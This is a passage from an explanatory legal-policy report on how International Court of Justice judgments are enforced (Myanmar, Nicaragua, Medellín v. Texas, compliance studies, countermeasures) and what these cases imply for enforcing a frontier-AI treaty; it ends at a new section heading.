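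Britain, France, Denmark, Latvia, Colombia, Somalia and Bahrain called on Myanmar to implement the judgment, according to DVB's account of the meeting (2026). Denmark also wanted states to stop selling weapons to Myanmar's army. France and Latvia argued that Article 94 gives the Council a responsibility to see the judgment carried out. Their argument goes further than the article, under which the Council "may" act if it considers this necessary.

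DVB published two differing accounts of the American position. The first lists the United States among the states that called for implementation. The second, from the next day, by သုတချမ်းသာ (2026), reports that the American ambassador was still studying the ruling, though he pressed the army to end the violence and free its detainees. The second account is more specific and probably closer to what he meant.

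China treated the crisis as Myanmar's internal affair and argued that sanctions and pressure would make it worse. It also warned against overstepping judicial authority in connection with the ruling. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that Myanmar was studying the judgment and had not refused to implement it, according to News Made Clear's *UN Security Council speakers urge Myanmar to implement Rohingya genocide ruling* (2026). Russia also denied that the situation threatened international peace.

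Each argument has a weakness. Myanmar's conduct is no longer a purely internal question, because the Court has confirmed its jurisdiction and ruled that Myanmar broke a treaty. Mosaddegh also called Iran's oil a domestic matter in 1951, but the Court had no jurisdiction in that case. The absence of a threat to peace would be a good reason not to use Chapter VII, but Article 94(2) does not mention such a threat. If Article 94(2) is a separate power, as some lawyers think, the Council could act under it without finding one.

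Nebenzia's claim about compliance is harder to answer. The United States openly rejected the 1986 judgment, whereas Myanmar has condemned the judgment against it but, according to Russia, has not refused to carry it out. A Council member that wants to wait can point to the two-year deadline. Wai Wai Nu, founder of the Women's Peace Network, told သုတချမ်းသာ that she did not expect the Council as a whole to take serious action against the army within those two years. She expected individual states to do more, as in Britain's case, and the Council to meet more often.

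On the same day, the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, a separate body of 47 states with no veto, did adopt a resolution. The resolution, which Pakistan introduced for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, urges Myanmar "to comply fully, promptly and in good faith" with the judgment. China dissociated itself from the consensus, while every other member supported the resolution, according to ABC News' *UN Human Rights Council adopts call for Myanmar to comply* (2026). The Human Rights Council cannot order sanctions, so its resolution has much the same value as the General Assembly's calls to the United States after 1986.

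### A request only The Gambia can make

Britain, not The Gambia, asked for the briefing, so it does not count as a fifth request for enforcement. It is unclear whether The Gambia has made its own request. Neither AsiaOne nor News Made Clear mentions one, or a draft resolution, in its account of the meeting, though either could exist. သုတချမ်းသာ describes the meeting as only a first discussion of compliance and what to do if Myanmar fails to comply.

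A formal request would still have some use, because it would put the judgment itself before the Council, separately from the civil war, and make members take a position on it. Nicaragua's second request had that effect. A resolution might even get the nine votes it needs. The seven members that DVB lists besides the United States, together with Pakistan, make eight, so it would need one more.

The vetoes are the larger obstacle. In January 2007 China and Russia both vetoed a draft resolution on Myanmar, arguing that its problems did not threaten international peace. In December 2022 they abstained on a weaker text, resolution 2669, which passed. It demanded an end to the violence but imposed no sanctions. Britain's minister, Rosalie Winterton, cited it at the December briefing. A call to comply with the judgment might pass in the same way, but an arms embargo or a freeze on the government's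 assets very probably would not.

Nicaragua's supporters could argue that the United States, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained. The Gambia has no such argument, because China and Russia are not parties to its dispute with Myanmar and may vote under any chapter of the Charter. The Soviet Union similarly protected Iran in 1951, but from an interim order that many members doubted, whereas Myanmar is protected from a final judgment of genocide. A state that hosted a frontier developer or its data centres could likewise avoid Council enforcement without a veto of its own if it had an ally among the five permanent members.

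### Seven years from application to judgment

| Stage | Date | Time since the application |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional measures | January 2020 | Ten weeks |
| Ruling on Myanmar's objections | July 2022 | Two years and eight months |
| Hearings on the merits | January 2026 | Six years and two months |
| Judgment | November 2026 | Seven years |
| Deadline for Myanmar's report | November 2028 | Nine years |

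Myanmar filed its objections to the case in January 2021, and the Court ruled on them a year and a half later. The written arguments on the merits took most of the next three and a half years, and the judges then deliberated for almost ten months. Nicaragua got its judgment in just over two years, but the United States had withdrawn from that case before the merits stage. Bosnia, whose opponent contested the case throughout, waited fourteen years for its judgment.

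OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, six days before The Gambia filed its application. If a state had sued over that model and the case had taken as long, the judgment would have concerned a system its developer had already replaced many times. The Court could order provisional measures soon enough to matter, but on a literal reading of Article 94(2) the Council can enforce only a judgment.

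## Why the route stays idle, and how often states comply anyway

The veto explains only part of the Council's failure to enforce the Court's judgments. Most states that lose a case eventually do most of what the judgment requires, so few winners need to ask for enforcement. States comply much less with provisional measures, which the Court often orders during a war.

### Why so few winners ask

The veto matters most when the losing state is a permanent member, as in Nicaragua's case, or is protected by one. In December 1979 the Court ordered Iran to release the American hostages in Tehran. The Council then deplored their continued detention as contrary to the order and threatened Iran with sanctions. The United States proposed the sanctions in January 1980, but the Soviet Union vetoed them, arguing that the crisis was a bilateral dispute outside Chapter VII (Ramsden and Jiang 2022, *The Dialogic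 Function of ICJ Provisional Measures Decisions*).

But winners also don't go to the Council when the loser has no such protection. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, finds this more puzzling than the Council's own inaction. In 1949 the Court ordered Albania to compensate Britain in the Corfu Channel case. Albania refused to pay, and the two governments did not settle the case until 1992. Britain tried other ways of collecting the money but never asked the Council to act under Article 94(2). The Soviet Union would probably have vetoed a request in the 1950s. But Albania broke with Moscow in 1961 and had no obvious protector on the Council until 1971, when its next ally, the People's Republic of China, took China's seat.

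Asking the Council to enforce a judgment strains relations, because the winning state has to accuse a government with which it may still be negotiating, and the Council may do nothing. Sebutinde, a judge of the Court, writes that the Council will not step in unless the breach is serious enough to threaten international peace. Honduras's complaint about a slow border survey fell far short of that. Breaches that do threaten peace tend to involve wars in which a permanent member has taken a side, so a veto is most likely when the Council has most reason to act.

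A request can still be useful as a threat. Llamzon argues that Honduras's letter made El Salvador more conciliatory and sped up work on the border. Paulson's *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (2004) says only that the complaints may have helped. El Salvador still applied to have the judgment revised before the two countries resumed marking the border in October 2002, which favours Paulson's more cautious reading.

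The Council has also helped when both sides have already agreed to carry out a judgment. In February 1994 the Court awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a border territory that Libya occupied. Once the two governments agreed on a withdrawal, the Council sent observers to monitor it. This was not enforcement under Article 94, since Libya was already leaving, and Paulson thinks the observers contributed little beyond symbolism.

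Some states that win at the Court are too weak to press their case. Nicaragua gave up its claim when it needed American aid. According to Bonafé, Mexico, a much larger country, wrote to the Council in 2014, 2017 and 2018 about a 2004 judgment that the United States had not carried out, and got no response. Garay and colleagues cite recent research showing that weaker states increasingly turn to the Court and are slightly more likely to win there. Many of these winners will have little leverage over the losing state.

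The route probably stays idle mainly because few states openly defy a final judgment. In 1949 the legal scholars Leland Goodrich and Edvard Hambro predicted that Article 94(2) would matter little in practice, because the difficulty had always been getting states to go before a tribunal, and those that went usually accepted the result. The veto and the weakness of some winning states matter in the few cases of open defiance. Requests are so rare that even specialists can miss one. Garay and colleagues state in a footnote that Nicaragua's request of October 1986 was the first and last under Article 94(2), but Llamzon describes one that Honduras made in 2002.

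### What the compliance studies count

Constanze Schulte's 2004 book follows up each of the Court's judgments from 1946 to 2003. Paulson's article from the same year concentrates on those since 1987. Llamzon looked at what happened next with the judgments Paulson considered most troublesome. In 2014, Judge Joan Donoghue of the ICJ offered a rough estimate of compliance, and in 2023 the lawyer Matei Alexianu estimated compliance with provisional measures.

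| Study | Rulings covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Schulte, 2004 | 27 cases with a judgment to carry out, 1946–2003 | Open disregard in only four |
| Paulson, 2004 | Judgments of 1946–1987 | Full compliance with 80% |
| Paulson, 2004 | 14 judgments, 1987–2004 | Full compliance with 60% |
| Llamzon, 2007 | Five troubled cases since 1986 | Substantial but imperfect compliance in almost all |
| Donoghue, 2014 | The Court's judgments overall | Compliance with about three quarters |
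| Alexianu, 2023 | Provisional measures | Compliance with about half, and falling |

Schulte's four cases of open disregard are Albania's refusal to pay Britain, Iceland's rejection of a 1974 ruling on fishing limits, Iran's detention of the hostages, and the American response to the judgment Nicaragua won. Llamzon found no open defiance of a final judgment in the twenty years after the Nicaragua case. Jones's *Why Comply?*, completed in December 2010, found substantial compliance since that case.

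These figures depend heavily on definitions. Llamzon counts a state as compliant if it accepts the judgment as final and makes a reasonable good-faith effort to carry it out, even if it complains loudly. Defiance means rejecting the judgment as invalid and refusing to comply. In a 2004 study of the Court's whole docket, Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams instead counted any delay of more than a year as non-compliance. That is a harsh test, because the states in Paulson's study that complied fully took more than two and a half years on average.

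Nigeria's case shows how much studies can differ in judging compliance. In October 2002 the Court awarded Cameroon the Bakassi peninsula, home to about 156,000 people by Nigeria's estimate. Nigeria rejected that part of the ruling, but then joined a UN-backed commission with Cameroon and withdrew its troops in August 2006. Ginsburg and McAdams classified the case as non-compliance, Paulson as partial compliance, and Llamzon, writing last, as full compliance.

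The fall in compliance that Paulson reports, from 80 to 60 per cent, is weak evidence of a trend because the later period has only fourteen judgments, so a single case moves the rate by about seven points. Paulson also relied on public sources and assumed compliance where there was little information and nobody had complained, so the study may have missed some failures to comply. Garay and colleagues conclude that compliance has declined, but their evidence for the past twenty years mainly concerns provisional measures.

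The evidence of a compliance problem is stronger for provisional measures. Schulte called the record "far from satisfactory" in 2004, but most of the orders in that study predated *LaGrand*, which settled that such orders are binding. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* puts compliance since that ruling at only about 50 per cent and finds that it is declining.

### The orders against Russia and Israel

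The hardest recent tests of compliance came from two wars. Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine partly by alleging genocide in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. Ukraine sued on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began, arguing that the allegation was false and that the Genocide Convention gave Russia no right to use force. On 16 March the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations immediately and to ensure that forces under its control or direction did not continue them. It also ordered both states not to aggravate the dispute.

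Russia refused and went on fighting. The judges had not required it to report on its compliance, although they had required this of Myanmar in 2020. Gapsa (2022) calls the omission surprising and suggests that the judges may have expected Russia to disobey.

In February 2024 the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claims about the invasion, and kept only the question of whether Ukraine itself had committed genocide. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that Russia's duty under the order to suspend operations probably lapsed at that point, although the general ban on using force still applied. The order Britain obtained against Iran lapsed the same way in 1952. When the Court issues an order before settling its jurisdiction, a reluctant state or Council member has a reason to wait. In Ukraine's case, the wait would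 have lasted almost two years.

In South Africa's case against Israel, the Court issued three orders in five months. The first, on 26 January 2024, required Israel to do everything in its power to prevent genocide in Gaza, to prevent and punish incitement, to let in humanitarian aid and to preserve evidence. At most two of the seventeen judges opposed any of these measures (Alexianu 2024, *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*). In March the Court called for immediate and effective action on aid, and on 24 May it ordered Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza.

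Garay and colleagues concluded in 2025 that Israel had not complied with the Court's orders. Israel denied breaking them. Part of the disagreement over Rafah was about wording. The Court told Israel to halt an offensive "which may inflict" destructive living conditions on Palestinians. Israel maintained that its operation did not create such conditions, so it read the order as not requiring it to stop. The order on humanitarian aid was much less ambiguous.

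In both cases, compliance would have meant halting or sharply restricting a war that the government considered vital. Russia also has its own veto, and the United States has long used its veto to protect Israel. For judging how states treat a ruling against their central security interests, these cases are a better guide than a high average compliance rate drawn mostly from border disputes.

The Court has since tried to make compliance easier to check. In December 2025 it amended its rules to make the parties' reports on provisional measures public, effective 2 February 2026, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026).

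### Why states comply without force

A judgment can help the losing government. Llamzon suggests Nigeria's leaders could not have given up Bakassi voluntarily, because the public strongly opposed it. Once the Court had ruled, they could blame a foreign institution for the loss and still present Nigeria as a country that respects the law. When Indonesia lost two islands to Malaysia in 2002, President Megawati Sukarnoputri said the country had never owned them and so had not lost them.

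States also benefit from settling a dispute. Qatar and Bahrain had come close to war over islands and waters in the Gulf. After the Court divided these between them in 2001, both accepted the result and prepared new oil and gas exploration, which is easier when nobody contests the boundary. A state that ignores a judgment also damages its reputation and gives its neighbours a reason to ignore judgments that favour it.

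In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches result from ambiguous rules, lack of capacity or the time it takes to change laws and institutions. They consider sanctions the wrong remedy for such breaches, as well as costly and hard to organise, and favour open reporting, technical help and ways of settling what a rule means.

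Several of the Court's cases fit this theory. Burkina Faso and Mali needed Swiss money to mark the border the Court had drawn. Honduras and El Salvador had to settle the status of about 15,000 people living on land the judgment divided between them. Honduras's constitution barred dual nationality and foreign ownership of land within 40 kilometres of the border, so the two governments needed a separate agreement in 1998. In 1997 the Court told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate over a project to dam the Danube, and years later they had still not agreed. Llamzon doubts that the Court gave them enough guidance.

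The theory does not explain Russia's conduct well. The order to suspend military operations was clear, and Russia was able to obey it. Ambiguity and lack of capacity also do not explain the American refusal to stop supporting the contras in 1986.

### Cases that states can afford to lose

A high compliance rate is also weak evidence that states would comply with a demanding treaty, because they can choose which disputes the Court may hear. Llamzon describes states moving towards accepting its jurisdiction only where they have already taken the worst possible judgment into account. According to figures he cites from the legal scholar Eric Posner, states concluded 9.7 treaties a year with a clause giving the Court jurisdiction between 1946 and 1965, but only 1.3 a year between 1986 and 2004. Negotiators who wanted such a clause in an AI treaty would be going against that trend.

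The Court's own procedure removes more of the difficult cases. Judge Shigeru Oda, who sat on the Court from 1976 to 2003, reviewed 47 cases that it had disposed of by the end of 1999. The state being sued contested jurisdiction in 28 of them. The Court dismissed 13 of these for lack of jurisdiction and the applicants withdrew two, so fewer than half of the 28 cases, the remaining 13, ended in a judgment that the defendant could disobey.

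Scholars disagree about whether willing defendants comply with judgments more often than unwilling ones. Using Ginsburg and McAdams's data, Eric Posner and John Yoo calculated in 2005 that states complied in 85.7 per cent of the cases that both sides had agreed to submit. The rate was 60 per cent where jurisdiction came from a treaty clause and 40 per cent where it came from general declarations.

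Llamzon replies that three of his five troubled cases came to the Court by agreement. Problem cases alone cannot establish a rate, but Paulson's full list of fourteen judgments gives him some support. Three of the five cases submitted by agreement ran into trouble, compared with two or three of the other nine. However, at least two of those nine judgments required nothing of the losing state, and the sample is too small to settle the question.

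George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom took the selection argument further in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it changes what states would have done without it. If a treaty only requires states to do what they already intended, nearly all of them will comply, and enforcement will look unnecessary.

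A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. A state that cares only about material costs and benefits will keep an agreement if

g ≤ p × c

where g is what it would gain from a breach, p is the probability that others respond and c is the cost of their response. In a shallow agreement g is close to zero, so the state complies even if nobody would punish a breach. As the limits become stricter, g rises, and either the probability or the cost of a response has to rise with it.

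The Chayeses could answer that this formula leaves out states' concern for law and reputation, and the Court's record shows that such motives have some force. But Downs and his co-authors better explain why compliance falls when the Court tells a state to stop a war. A strict limit on frontier AI would be a deep agreement in their sense, because a state that let its developer exceed it could gain a commercial or military lead. The Court's average compliance rate would therefore be a poor reason to leave enforcement out of such a treaty.

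### Enforcement by every state

Garay and colleagues propose to bypass the Security Council by letting any state, not only the one that won the case, respond to non-compliance with countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take to bring another state back into compliance. For example, a state might suspend landing rights it had promised the other's airlines by treaty. The measure must be reversible and proportionate. A state does not need this justification for unfriendly but lawful acts, such as cancelling an arms purchase.

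Normally only a state injured by a breach may take countermeasures. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on developing international law, left open whether other states may do so, and called the practice "embryonic" and "controversial". Garay and colleagues try to answer the question through obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to all others, such as the bans on aggression and genocide. They argue that a state that breaks such an obligation wrongs every state, and that each may respond.

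Their more ambitious claim is that the duty to obey the Court is itself owed to all states, even when the case is a minor boundary dispute. International law forbids states to settle disputes by force, so they need a peaceful alternative, and the Court is the principal one. A state that ignores a ruling weakens that alternative for everyone. The claim covers provisional measures but not advisory opinions, and so would avoid the doubt about whether Article 94(2) applies to provisional measures. A narrower version, based on the Charter and the Court's Statute, holds that each party to them owes the duty to all the other parties.

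Practice in the General Assembly gives this some support. The Assembly called for compliance with a judgment in its resolutions for Nicaragua, and did so once more for Mexico in December 2018. Bonafé finds that many delegates in those debates treated compliance as a duty owed to the whole international community. But the resolution for Mexico passed by only 69 votes to 4, with 66 abstentions, a weaker result than Nicaragua's. Some of the states that abstained or voted against it considered the matter a bilateral dispute.

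Garay and colleagues want the Assembly to do more than appeal to the losing state. It could create a permanent "Outcasting Council" to monitor compliance and coordinate countermeasures. It could also suspend a state from some UN bodies, as it suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council in 2022. In September 2024, after an advisory opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory, the Assembly called on states to impose travel bans and asset freezes on people and companies that help maintain Israel's presence there. Each government decides whether to impose them.

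The paper answers four objections. One is that the law already gives enforcement to the Security Council and makes a judgment binding only on the parties. The paper replies that Article 94 says the Council "may" act but doesn't rule out action by others, and that the limit concerns who must obey, not to whom they owe obedience. This reading is reasonable, but it shows only that the text leaves room for the theory, which states would still have to accept.

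Another objection is that countermeasures by dozens of states would cause chaos. Garay and colleagues answer that states would have to wait for a ruling and could not use force, and that their combined response would have to be proportionate. They also say that defying the Court usually does other states only mild harm, which justifies only modest measures. But elsewhere they call the harm to the Court "significant" and say that the response should be strong enough to make the state comply. These positions are hard to reconcile, because modest measures might be lawful but still fail to sway a government that has much to gain from disobedience.

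Critics might also fear that powerful states would make the most use of the right to take countermeasures. Proponents reply that weaker states could act together, and that uneven enforcement is better than none. To readers who distrust a stronger world court in general, they reply that a ban on war needs some peaceful substitute, and that wider countermeasures are more achievable than a global democracy.

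Western states have already imposed large, coordinated sanctions on Russia, including a freeze on more than $300 billion of its central bank's assets. In September 2025, after more than three years of sanctions, Russia was still fighting in Ukraine. The sanctions had wider aims than compliance with the Court's order, and they may have limited what Russia could do. Still, they show that countermeasures can bypass a Security Council veto without securing compliance. Small states acting together would have even less leverage if they depended on the offending state for trade, security or technology.

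## Medellín v. Texas: a binding judgment without domestic force

Countermeasures and Council resolutions put pressure on a government, but a government that wants to comply with a judgment may lack the legal power to do so at home. After the ICJ ruled for Mexico in 2004, President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to the judgment. Texas refused, the US Supreme Court sided with Texas, and Texas executed one of the prisoners the judgment covered. The Supreme Court relied partly on Article 94(2) and the American veto.

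### From the judgment to the execution

Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, authorities must tell arrested foreigners without delay that they may ask their consulate for help. Police in several American states had not told this to Mexicans who were later sentenced to death. Mexico sued the United States under the convention's Optional Protocol, a separate treaty that gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes about the convention. On 31 March 2004, in *Avena*, the court found by fourteen votes to one that the United States had breached the convention in the cases of 51 Mexicans.

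Mexico had asked the Court to annul the convictions. The Court instead ordered the United States to review and reconsider each case "by means of its own choosing", to find out whether the lack of consular help had harmed the defence. State rules that barred late claims could not prevent this review.

José Ernesto Medellín, one of the 51, had lived in the United States since early childhood. A Texas court sentenced him to death for his part in the 1993 rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. He first complained about the missing consular notice after his direct appeal had failed, and the Texas courts held that this was too late.

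On 28 February 2005 Bush issued a memorandum stating that the United States would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later his government gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Optional Protocol. As in the Nicaragua case, withdrawal prevented future lawsuits but left the existing judgment in place. Medellín then applied again in Texas, relying on the judgment and the memorandum. The state's highest criminal court dismissed his application. On 25 March 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Medellín v. Texas*.

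In June, Mexico asked the Court to interpret its 2004 judgment. On 16 July the Court ordered the United States to take all measures necessary to prevent the execution of Medellín and four other Mexicans while the request was pending, unless they received the required review. On 5 August, in a second decision also called *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to delay Medellín's execution. The majority noted that legislators had not acted in the four months since its March ruling. Texas executed Medellín the same day.

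The International Court of Justice, in *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 31 March 2004* (2009), found unanimously that the United States had breached the July order. It held that the United States faced obstacles in domestic law, but that these "cannot relieve it of its obligation". It also held that nothing in *Avena* required American courts to apply the judgment directly. The United States could choose how to comply, including through new legislation, as long as it did so within a reasonable time. On that point the ruling was consistent with the Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín*, because the United States was bound and its own law determined who had to act.

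The federal government could have done more. Mexico complained that Washington did not support Medellín's last request for a delay and had turned to Congress very late. Some state authorities complied without any federal law. In May 2004 Oklahoma's governor commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51, citing the Court's ruling among his reasons, and an Oklahoma court ordered a hearing on whether the lack of notice had harmed Torres.

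Congress never passed the necessary statute. In July 2011 the Supreme Court refused to delay the execution of Humberto Leal García, one of the four others named in the 2008 order, to give Congress time to pass one, and Texas executed him too. When Mexico took the matter to the General Assembly in 2018, it cited the Assembly's 1986 resolution for Nicaragua as a precedent (Government of Mexico, 2018). The United Nations reported that the United States voted against the resulting call for compliance.

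### The Supreme Court's use of Article 94(2)

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, accepted that *Avena* bound the United States under international law. The dispute was whether it also bound judges in Texas. The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but the Supreme Court has long distinguished self-executing treaties, which become federal law when the United States ratifies them, from non-self-executing ones. The latter create duties towards other states, but American courts cannot enforce those duties until Congress passes a law to implement them. Congress had passed no such law for ICJ judgments, so Medellín had to show that the treaties behind *Avena* were self-executing.

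Roberts read the Optional Protocol as giving the Court only jurisdiction, since a state can agree to appear before a tribunal without agreeing to obey it. The duty to obey comes from Article 94(1) of the Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply". Roberts read these words as a promise that governments would act later, not as an instruction to judges.

Roberts then turned to the second paragraph, whose only remedy for non-compliance is recourse to the Council. He took the choice of a political remedy as evidence that the drafters did not mean domestic courts to enforce judgments. The remedy is also uncertain, because the Council acts only if it considers action necessary and the United States can veto it. The president and Senate knew this when they accepted the Charter, and Roberts concluded that they had always regarded non-compliance as an option. If judges had to apply the Court's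 judgments automatically, he reasoned, that option would disappear because "there would be nothing to veto."

The American veto therefore weakened Mexico's judgment without a vote in the Council. The veto's existence helped persuade American judges that they had no duty to enforce the ruling, even though the president wanted it carried out.

Roberts also relied on the Court's Statute, under which a judgment binds only the parties to the case, and Medellín, as an individual, could not be a party. He added that nobody had identified any country that treated the Court's judgments as binding in its own courts, although 47 states were parties to the Optional Protocol.

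Roberts's account of the veto conflates enforcement with the duty to comply, which the Charter separates. A veto can block enforcement, but the losing state still has an unconditional duty to comply under Article 94(1), so non-compliance by the United States was politically possible but unlawful. Roberts also called the American veto "unqualified" without discussing the duty to abstain, although the Council's practice in 1986 supports that description.

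Bush's memorandum could not give the judgment domestic force. His lawyers argued that the treaties obliging the United States to comply implicitly authorised the president to implement them. Roberts replied that the president's job is to execute the laws Congress makes. If the Senate approved a treaty on the understanding that it would have no domestic force, a president who gave it such force would be acting against the Senate's wishes. The president could still seek compliance through diplomacy, persuasion or any other lawful means. But only a self-executing treaty, approved by two thirds of the Senate, or an implementing statute could turn the obligation into law that overrode Texas's rules.

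### The dissent and Justice Stevens's waiting period

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, thought the majority was looking for words about domestic effect that treaties almost never contain. Britain nearly always needs an act of Parliament to give a treaty domestic effect, while the Netherlands applies many treaties directly. Because countries differ in this way, negotiators have little reason to write a single rule into the treaty, and Breyer argued that the absence of one proves nothing. He listed 29 cases in which the Supreme Court had treated treaty provisions as self-executing. Instead of looking for explicit words, he proposed asking whether a provision deals with the kind of question judges normally decide, as the review of a criminal conviction plainly does.

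Breyer compared *Avena* to an arbitration over a contract. If two parties agree to binding arbitration on whether "grain" includes rye, and the arbitrator decides that it does, the contract covers rye. The United States had similarly agreed to let the World Court settle the meaning of the consular convention, which he considered self-executing. He also warned that the majority's approach would weaken about 70 American treaties with similar clauses, many of them on commerce and property.

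Breyer answered that Article 94(2) concerns what happens after a state decides not to comply. Neither the president nor Congress had decided that here. Even if the judgment had automatic force, Congress could still override it with a new statute, since a later federal law prevails over a treaty in American courts. This is a good answer to the claim that there would be nothing left to veto, because the United States could still refuse to comply in practice, though Congress would have to do so openly.

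Breyer's approach might still not help with frontier AI. He conceded that some rulings are better left to the political branches than to the courts, and gave military hostilities and the handling of nuclear material as examples. Judges could easily treat a ruling on a model with military uses the same way.

Justice John Paul Stevens found the case closer than Roberts did, but agreed that the Charter left the decision to the political branches. He mentioned two ways of making international rulings enforceable. The first is a treaty provision like the one in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has not ratified. It gives a special chamber's decisions on seabed disputes the same force in each member state as orders of that state's highest court. The second is an act of Congress giving the ICJ's judgments domestic force after a waiting period, during which the political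 branches could intervene.

### Chemical weapons and the limit in Bond

The Chemical Weapons Convention is not self-executing either, but it avoids much of this difficulty by requiring states to pass laws against private violations. Under Article VII, each party must prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and organisations such as companies) from doing what the convention forbids to states, and must pass penal legislation. The penalties may be criminal or administrative, according to the OPCW, which oversees the convention.

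The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and Congress passed the implementing act the next year. The act closely follows the treaty's wording and makes it a federal crime for any person to develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon. Offenders can go to prison for any term of years, and face life imprisonment or the death penalty if a victim dies. Prosecutors can bring charges as soon as someone violates the act, without a ruling from an international court.

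The U.S. Supreme Court limited this law's reach in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

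SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States* reports that all nine justices voted to reverse the conviction. Roberts, again writing for the majority, acknowledged that the act's definitions were extremely broad and, on the government's reading, would cover a parent who considered poisoning the goldfish with vinegar. He reasoned that Congress normally leaves local crime to the states, and that courts should expect a clear statement if it means to do otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) explains that the Court ruled on what Congress intended, not on its constitutional authority. The justices did not decide how far a treaty can extend the powers of Congress, so *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 precedent that favours broad powers, still stands.

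*Bond* would probably not protect a frontier developer that exceeded a clear limit. Training a model for a national or world market is unlike the quarrel between neighbours in that case. Congress could also regulate it under its power over interstate commerce, an argument that prosecutors had given up in Bond's case. The ruling matters more for drafting. If Congress copied a sweeping treaty definition such as "dangerous AI system", a developer could argue for a narrow reading. A threshold in training compute would leave less room for that argument.

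### What American and Chinese law would need

Suppose the Court ruled that the United States had let a developer exceed a treaty limit. If the treaty used only the Charter's language on compliance, no American judge could rely on that ruling to order the company to stop. The president could use powers that existing statutes grant, but could not create new ones by issuing a memorandum based on the treaty.

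Congress would therefore have to pass a statute that prohibits companies from exceeding the limit, authorises an agency to inspect data centres and halt a training run, and lets courts back the agency with injunctions and penalties. If Congress wanted international rulings to have force at home, the statute would have to provide for that too. Congress has done this for awards under an investment treaty, but only for the money owed. Roberts noted that American courts do not generally enforce foreign judgments that order someone to act or stop acting, and an order to stop training a model would be of that kind.

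Stevens's waiting period, which was 120 days in his example of fishery agreements, might make such a law easier to pass. But a large data centre could complete a training run of 10^26 operations long before 120 days had passed, so the agency would also need power to suspend training in the meantime.

A self-executing treaty could replace part of the statute. It would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and courts would still generally presume that it gave private parties no right to sue. Congress could later override either the treaty or the statute with an ordinary law.

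China's constitution does not settle whether treaties have direct force in domestic courts. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, approves important treaties. Courts have applied some of them directly, mainly in civil and commercial cases with a foreign element. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to take appropriate measures to implement treaties, but prohibits implementation that harms sovereignty, national security or the public interest. The government could cite that restriction to excuse a breach.

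To bind a Chinese developer securely, Beijing would need a domestic law or regulation containing the treaty's limits. The State Council, China's cabinet, can issue regulations with administrative penalties, as it did for controlled chemicals in 1995, but only the legislature or its Standing Committee can create crimes. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI would not have been enough, because they governed services offered to the public and exempted companies' internal research and development.

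The Chinese government can act quickly against a company when it wants to. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing firm Didi listed its shares in New York, China's internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. A lack of legal authority is probably a smaller obstacle in China than in the United States. The harder problem is that a foreign government would have little chance of getting a Chinese court to make the regulator act.

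### A court with jurisdiction over developers

An international body with its own jurisdiction over developers would not have to wait for the home state to bring a case. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, argues that treaty designers should study the International Criminal Court (ICC) for this purpose. The ICC, which is separate from the ICJ, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Pearce does not claim that its model would transfer neatly, but considers it the leading example of international enforcement against parties other than states.

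Pearce would borrow the ICC's rule of complementarity, under which the court steps in only when national authorities are unwilling or genuinely unable to prosecute. Under a similar rule for AI, the home state would have the first chance to deal with its developer. Pearce would also borrow the duties of ICC members to cooperate with investigations, since a developer's staff, offices and data centres may be in different countries. Pearce also worries that a company could build a forbidden system where rules are lax and profit from it elsewhere. National regulators would struggle to check a company's conduct in every country where it operates, and an international body could do it for them.

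Pearce raises several of the objections. The ICC can try only individuals, whereas the likely offender under an AI treaty is a company. This is mainly a matter of drafting, since a new treaty could cover companies or make their executives personally liable. Exceeding a limit on AI development may also seem far less serious than genocide. Pearce replies that the possible scale of harm justifies some penalty, and points to the fines in the EU's AI Act, which suggests that an administrative body might work better than a criminal court. Pearce also thinks states are unlikely to accept an international criminal court for AI.

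The ICC's record supports that doubt. The United States, China and Russia are not members, and the court has no police force. In September 2024 Mongolia, a member, received Vladimir Putin and did not arrest him, despite an ICC warrant. An AI body would also depend on governments. It could order an American developer to stop training, but only American authorities could shut down a data centre in Texas, and after *Medellín* they would need a domestic law to enforce the order. The body would have more influence over what a developer did abroad, where member states could arrest visiting executives, seize the company's local assets or keep its products off their markets, if their own laws allowed it.

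## When the violator is a company: CFC-11 and seabed mining

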